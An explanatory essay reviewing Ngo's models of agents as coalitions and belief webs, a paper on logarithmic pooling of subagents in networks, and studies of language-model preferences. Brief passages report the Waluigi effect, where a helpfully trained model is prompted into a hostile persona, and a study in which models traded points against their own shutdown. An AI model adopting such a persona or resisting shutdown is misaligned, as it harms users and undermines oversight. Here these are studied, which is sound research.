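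In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo says his inside view is that the principles of agency are the same at all scales, and infers that economics, sociology and politics can help with the technical problem of aligning AI. This is a reason to look for a common theory, but it doesn't answer the objection. He does answer the claim that individual agents who listen to each other would be enough. He argues that economists could in principle treat every company as a set of separate contracts among its employees, but would then find it much harder to see things like a fight over company policy.

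### From votes to drives

In 2026 Ngo began to describe goals in a way that doesn't depend on elections. *On Goal-Models* contrasts a utility function, which can score any state of the world but usually depends only on simple features, with a detailed picture of what one wants. An architect may know how each part of an ideal cathedral should fit with the rest, yet be unable to say whether a 40% chance of one flawed cathedral is better than a 60% chance of another. She works towards the picture from wherever she is. Ngo still uses the parliament as a comparison for a mind's picture of the world, which may consist of many partial models that sometimes disagree, and asks how these models reach enough agreement to make a prediction.

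In *agents as webs of beliefs*, Ngo goes further and treats traders as a first step towards explaining what concepts are. When the front half of a cat comes around a corner, a "cat" trader would bet that the back half will follow, and its bets would shape what the agent expects to see. But traders in logical induction bet on statements, not on other traders, so the market has only two layers. Ngo wants concepts to be built out of other concepts, as they are in the brain or a deep neural network. He doesn't know how to do this, partly because traders are more or less profitable rather than true or false.

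In Ngo's model, actions are self-fulfilling beliefs, as in the LessWrong sequence that builds on this framework. For goals, Ngo starts from active inference and shows the problem with it. Suppose a runner thinks she has a 36% chance of winning next month's race if she trains and a 4% chance if she doesn't. She also thinks there is a 25% chance that she will train, so her overall chance of winning is 12%. To make winning a goal, active inference would fix her chance of winning artificially high, say at 28%. Her beliefs are consistent again if her chance of training rises to 75%, and because that belief is self-fulfilling, she becomes more likely to train.

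This has two problems. First, if she wants to win, she should be certain to train, and the 75% only reflects an arbitrary choice of number. Second, if the goal were fixed at 50%, no amount of training would make her beliefs consistent, so she would have to believe something false about the race.

Ngo's remedy is a "drive" that pulls her probability of winning upward without setting it to a fixed value. Evidence anchors her belief about the effect of training. Nothing anchors her belief about whether she will train, since whatever probability she assigned would come true, so the drive changes that belief.

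Ngo doesn't give equations, but one way to model the anchors is as springs. Let x be her probability of training, a her chance of winning if she trains and b her chance if she doesn't. A drive of strength h pushes up her overall chance of winning, xa + (1 − x)b, while springs of stiffness k hold a near 0.36 and b near 0.04. As long as a is larger than b, the drive pushes x upward until it reaches 1, where a settles at 0.36 + h/k. If h/k is 0.01, she trains for certain and is only slightly too optimistic, at 37% instead of 36%. With a weaker drive she still trains for certain, and the error shrinks towards zero.

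If a second drive of strength r pulls her towards resting, and both drives are very weak, she trains when 0.32h is greater than r, as would an expected-utility maximizer who values winning at h and resting at r. Ngo hopes to define fully rational agents as the limit where drives are tiny compared with the anchors, an idea he credits to the researcher davidad. He expects people's drives to be much stronger, so that their desires distort their beliefs.

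Like the market, the belief web tolerates inconsistency and can handle statements about itself. It has no auction, because the agent takes an action when it believes strongly enough that it will, and no vote, because goals get their force from drives that evolution may have built in. It also explains internal conflict differently. A woman may conclude that she ought to train and still not do it, because habit and her view of herself as lazy also affect what she expects to do. A former alcoholic may protect his sobriety by making it part of his identity, which makes drinking harder to imagine.

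The web can also get stuck. If the runner wrongly believed that training would lower her chance of winning to 2%, the same drive would push x down to 0, and she would never find out she was wrong. Garrabrant's agent had the same problem with the $10 note. Ngo hopes that a web able to explore hypothetical situations without interference from its current beliefs could gradually move to a better set of beliefs, but he hasn't worked out how.

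Ngo also discusses a possible change to the market, which Garrabrant suggested to him. Traders in a logical inductor respond to prices, but they could instead see each other's orders before trading. Each order would be a function of all the others, and the market would look for a set of orders that satisfied every function at once.

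## Pooled beliefs and the search for subagents in trained networks

Ngo proved very little about his coalitional agent, but he co-wrote a paper with many proofs about a narrower model. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2026, first released in September 2025), Lee, Kondor and Ngo treat a neural network as a group of subagents that merge their probabilities, and ask when every member gains from belonging to the group.

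### An agent as a set of probabilities

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. Lee and colleagues model agents in general this way. Following active inference, they treat an agent's probabilities as both what it expects and what it tries to bring about. Agent i has a probability distribution Pᵢ over a finite set of outcomes and a welfare function Wᵢ that gives each outcome a number.

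The group's distribution P is the logarithmic pool of its members' distributions:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z.

The weights βᵢ sum to 1, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Many neural networks add up numerical contributions and then convert the totals to probabilities, which amounts to logarithmic pooling.

An agent gains by joining if its average welfare is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own. Let Qᵢ(o) = P(o)/Pᵢ(o), the factor by which joining changes the probability of outcome o. The average of Qᵢ under Pᵢ is 1, so the agent's gain is

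E_P[Wᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[Wᵢ] = Cov_Pᵢ(Wᵢ, Qᵢ).

The agent gains when this covariance is positive, meaning that the group tends to raise the probability of outcomes the agent likes.

If welfare can be anything, it is easy to make everyone gain. Suppose one agent gives rain 90% and wants sunshine, while another gives sunshine 90% and wants rain. With equal weights the pool gives each 50%, and both agents are better off. (This would be wishful thinking if the probabilities were only forecasts. The gain is real only if the group brings about outcomes with the pooled probabilities.)

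For their main results, Lee and colleagues set Wᵢ(o) = log Pᵢ(o), so an agent prefers outcomes it considers more probable. They chose the logarithm because language models learn by maximizing the log probability of their training text.

### A greeting that suits both parts

Suppose a language model that is about to greet someone has a casual part and a formal part with equal weights. Both parts favor "hello" but differ on the alternatives.

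| | "Hello" | "Hey" | "Greetings" | Casual part's welfare | Formal part's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual part alone | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.358 | |
| Formal part alone | 90% | 1% | 9% | | −0.358 |
| Logarithmic pool | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% | −0.318 | −0.318 |
| Linear pool | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.445 | −0.445 |

The logarithmic pool takes geometric means, and the geometric mean of 9% and 1% is 3%. The three means are 90%, 3% and 3%, and dividing them by their total of 96% gives the probabilities in the table. Both parts gain 0.040 under this pool. Under the linear pool, which takes ordinary averages, both parts lose 0.088.

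The casual part assigns a much lower probability to "greetings" than to "hey". The linear pool moves four percentage points from "hey" to "greetings". The logarithmic pool lowers "hey" by almost six points but raises "greetings" by only about two, and the rest goes to "hello".

Lee and colleagues prove that under a linear pool, at least one member loses unless all members are identical. An average of different distributions is more uncertain than its members are on average, which lowers the members' average log score.

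With only two possible outcomes, the logarithmic pool fails as well. If agent i gives one outcome probability xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the agent's gain is

(x − xᵢ) ln(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)).

Suppose one agent gives "yes" a probability of 90% and the other gives it 60%. With equal weights, the pool gives it about 79%, so the first agent loses 0.25 and the second gains 0.08. Lee and colleagues prove the result for two agents, but the same reasoning covers any number. The pool's probability lies between those of its members, so the pool is always less confident than its most confident member.

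With three or more outcomes, any number of agents can all gain strictly under any fixed weights, as long as no agent has all the weight. The proof generalizes the greeting example by giving the agents a shared strong favorite and giving each one a minor favorite that the others consider nearly impossible. But for some sets of agents, no positive weights let them all gain.

The impossibility results for two outcomes and for linear pools both depend on defining welfare as the log of an agent's own probabilities. The rain example has two outcomes and works under either pool, because its agents want the weather they consider unlikely.

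The gain is also a weak reason to join a group. Both parts gain because the model says "hello" more often, but the casual part could raise its welfare to −0.105 without a partner by always saying "hello". It does worse alone only because in the theory it draws words at random.

The group, too, has a utility function without being an expected-utility maximizer. Its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but the group picks outcomes at random, with probabilities proportional to e^utility, instead of always choosing the best one.

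### Weights that learn and weights that don't

In a Kelly market, the price is a linear pool of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by their shares of the money. If the casual and formal parts were Kelly bettors with equal wealth and the next greeting was "greetings", the formal part would end up with 90% of the money, because it had given that word nine times the probability that the casual part had. In Lee and colleagues' group, the weights stay the same whatever happens.

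Fixed weights do less harm in a logarithmic pool than in a linear one. If the members agree on how likely some evidence was under each outcome, they all update by multiplying their probabilities by the same factors, which multiplies the pool by those factors too. The logarithmic pool therefore follows Bayes' rule without changing its weights, whereas a linear pool would also have to shift weight towards the members who had predicted the evidence better. But if the members disagree about these likelihoods, a logarithmic pool with fixed weights cannot shift weight towards the members whose likelihoods prove more accurate.

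Even a single member can veto an outcome in a logarithmic pool by giving it zero probability, but not in a linear pool. A linear pool is equivalent to picking one member at random and letting it decide, much like the random ballot in Ngo's coalitional agent.

### Splitting an agent into parts

If an agent in a group splits into parts that divide its weight among them, and the parts' distributions pool to the agent's original one, the group's distribution doesn't change. But some parts may not benefit from the group, even if the original agent did.

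For example, the casual part could split into a strict half that gives "greetings" 0.1% and a tolerant half that gives it about 9%, with "hello" still ten times as probable as "hey" in both. The model greets people as before, but the strict half now loses 0.07 by belonging to the group, while the tolerant half gains 0.25. Identical copies would each gain as much as the original. However, no agent can split into nearly identical versions of itself that all strictly gain from being pooled.

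Lee and colleagues also prove that any distribution without zeros can be split into any number of distinct parts, with any weights. Even if several of the parts are fixed in advance, others can be found to complete the pool. This flexibility suits a theory meant to apply at every scale, but it also means that finding a decomposition of a network is almost no evidence that the network really has those parts.

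### Luigi and Waluigi

Some researchers have noticed that training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to prompt the model into playing a hostile character. They call this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's nasty counterpart in Nintendo's games.

A theorem by Lee and colleagues treats a model as a logarithmic pool of personas. Suppose training raises the weight of a benevolent persona, Luigi, but must leave the model's overall distribution almost unchanged. To cancel Luigi's extra influence, either personas that resemble Luigi must lose weight or personas that have the opposite effect must gain it.

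The paper also gives a special case in which Waluigi is the only opposing persona and none of the others lose weight, and concludes that Waluigi's weight must rise. This case is impossible because the weights always add up to 1. If Luigi's weight rises and none of the others fall, Waluigi's must fall. The general theorem still applies if a neutral persona loses weight. For instance, Luigi and Waluigi could each gain two percentage points while a persona that favors no outcome loses four. But the theorem assumes that the model behaves almost as it did before, so Waluigi's gain doesn't show that hostile behavior becomes more likely.

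In a second theorem, Lee and colleagues compare two ways of making a bad outcome less likely when training can make only very small changes to the model. Bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it can reduce the outcome's probability more than reinforcing Luigi alone. They include no experiments on either theorem and present the analysis as a theoretical baseline, noting that the parts need not match any circuit or recognizable persona in a real network.

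### Do models' choices fit one ranking?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence that trained models have a single utility function in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot, and had 23 language models choose between two at a time. They then fitted a utility to each event, allowing it to vary randomly around an average.

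In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Larger models' choices also fitted the utilities better, and their utilities for gambles were closer to the average utility of the possible outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

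The models in the study had to answer "A" or "B". *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that high-level findings from the study did not replicate when models could also say they were indifferent. In the paper's own survey experiments, trivial changes, such as reversing the order of the answers, often shifted a model's responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

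A forced choice also hides incomplete preferences, since even a committee whose members veto every swap has to pick something. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer "equal" or "depends", but excludes both answers when it ranks the models' values. Slightly improving one option, as in the job-seeker's test, could help show whether a model was indifferent between the two or unable to rank them.

Another objection was that no real painting was at stake. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer preference cycles. They were also more inclined to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious than when it was creative.

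Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, found much less order. Eight models played a game for points in which one option involved a cost or benefit to the model, such as shutdown or free time, with an intensity from 0 to 10. Of 48 combinations of model and scenario, only five showed coherent trade-offs, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. This is weaker evidence against a utility function than it seems, because a model that always takes the points, however severe the threat, is still choosing consistently.

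A model's choices between outcomes may also fail to guide its other behavior. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of seven models' held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. The fitted utilities describe how these models answer questions about outcomes, but the models did not work harder for the outcomes they ranked highest.

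### Or several rankings?

If a model sometimes prefers A to B and sometimes B to A, it may have one ranking and make mistakes, or it may have several rankings and use a different one each time. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes both possibilities and notes that inconsistent answers are not necessarily irrational in either case.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, compared the two on seven open-weight models. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each set had 50 items, and each model saw every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

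Chawla and colleagues first tested whether a single ranking with random errors could explain the answers. If it could, a model that usually chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C at least as reliably as it makes either of those choices. In nearly every combination of model and task, the models broke this rule more than chance would explain.

This rules out a ranking whose errors are equally large for every item, but Mazeika and colleagues allowed some items to be noisier than others. Suppose a model values A most on average, but its valuation of A varies widely. It might choose B over C almost every time and A over C only three times in four, which breaks the rule even though the model has a single ranking. Cycles are harder to explain with a single ranking. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old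 woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Combining several consistent rankings can produce such a cycle, as the majority votes of Pam, Max and Olga did.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings to each model's answers. The effective number of rankings, which counts rarely used ones for less, varied a great deal:

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City sizes | Half-lives |
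|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

People's answers to the moral dilemmas needed about 2.6 rankings. For most combinations of model and task, the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking.

The city-size results give a reason not to treat every ranking as a subagent with its own values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. That looks like confusion about Denver, and some of the moral rankings could also reflect confusion. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors correlated across items could look like several rankings, and that nothing outside the choice data confirms the rankings they found.

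### What consistent choices leave open

Even consistent choices could come from several parts. In the usual statistical model of paired choices, each item has a score, and the odds of choosing A over B are e raised to the difference between their scores. If several parts score the items differently and their probabilities are pooled logarithmically, the pooled odds are the weighted geometric mean of the parts' odds. For example, if one part favors A by nine to one and an equally weighted part is neutral, the pool favors A by three to one.

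Taking a geometric mean of the odds is the same as averaging the scores, so the pool makes exactly the same choices as a single agent with the average scores, however much its parts disagree. If subagents combined as in Lee and colleagues' theory, no experiment with paired choices could detect them.

Subagents that take turns are usually easier to detect, but not always. Suppose a model uses the ranking A, B, C 60% of the time and the reverse ranking 40% of the time. It then chooses A over B, B over C and A over C 60% of the time each, so its majority choices contain no cycles. Mazeika and colleagues scored their utility functions on how well these predicted a model's more frequent choice in each pair. A single utility function would get a perfect score here, even though 40% of the answers came from a subagent with the reverse ranking.

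Turn-taking is also the only kind of combination that Chawla and colleagues tested. Their mixture is a linear pool with fixed weights, and every question has two possible answers. Lee and colleagues' theorems imply that, under either condition alone, the parts cannot all gain from belonging to the mixture. So even if the several rankings are real, they don't form the mutually beneficial group that the theory describes, and they don't show that the parts bet or bargain with each other.

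Choices reflect beliefs as well as values. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, for a diagnosis. If a model diagnoses the disease while giving it a 20% chance, it must consider missing a real case at least four times as bad as a false alarm. If it gives the disease a 50% chance, it need only consider the two errors equally bad. The diagnosis alone is consistent with either set of values. Yamin and colleagues found that the models' decisions were partly consistent with their stated probabilities, but that the models were poor at describing the trade-offs their decisions implied.

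Researchers have therefore also looked inside the networks. Mazeika and colleagues predicted an outcome's fitted utility from a model's internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models. This shows that the activity contains information about the utility, but a total of scores from several parts of the model could be just as easy to predict.

Evidence about personas suggests more directly that a model has parts. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, isolated subsets of a model's parameters that produce particular personas, including opposites such as introvert and extrovert, without further training. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that personas can help pick out individual minds in a language model because they have stable beliefs, values and traits.

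Whether personas have their own beliefs may depend on how the personas arise. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used internal activity to track which statements a model represents as true. Prompting a model to play a historical figure changed its answers but left these representations mostly intact. This looks more like one set of beliefs behind several characters than like Lee and colleagues' separate distributions. Deeper character training began to shift the representations, most clearly in the larger model.
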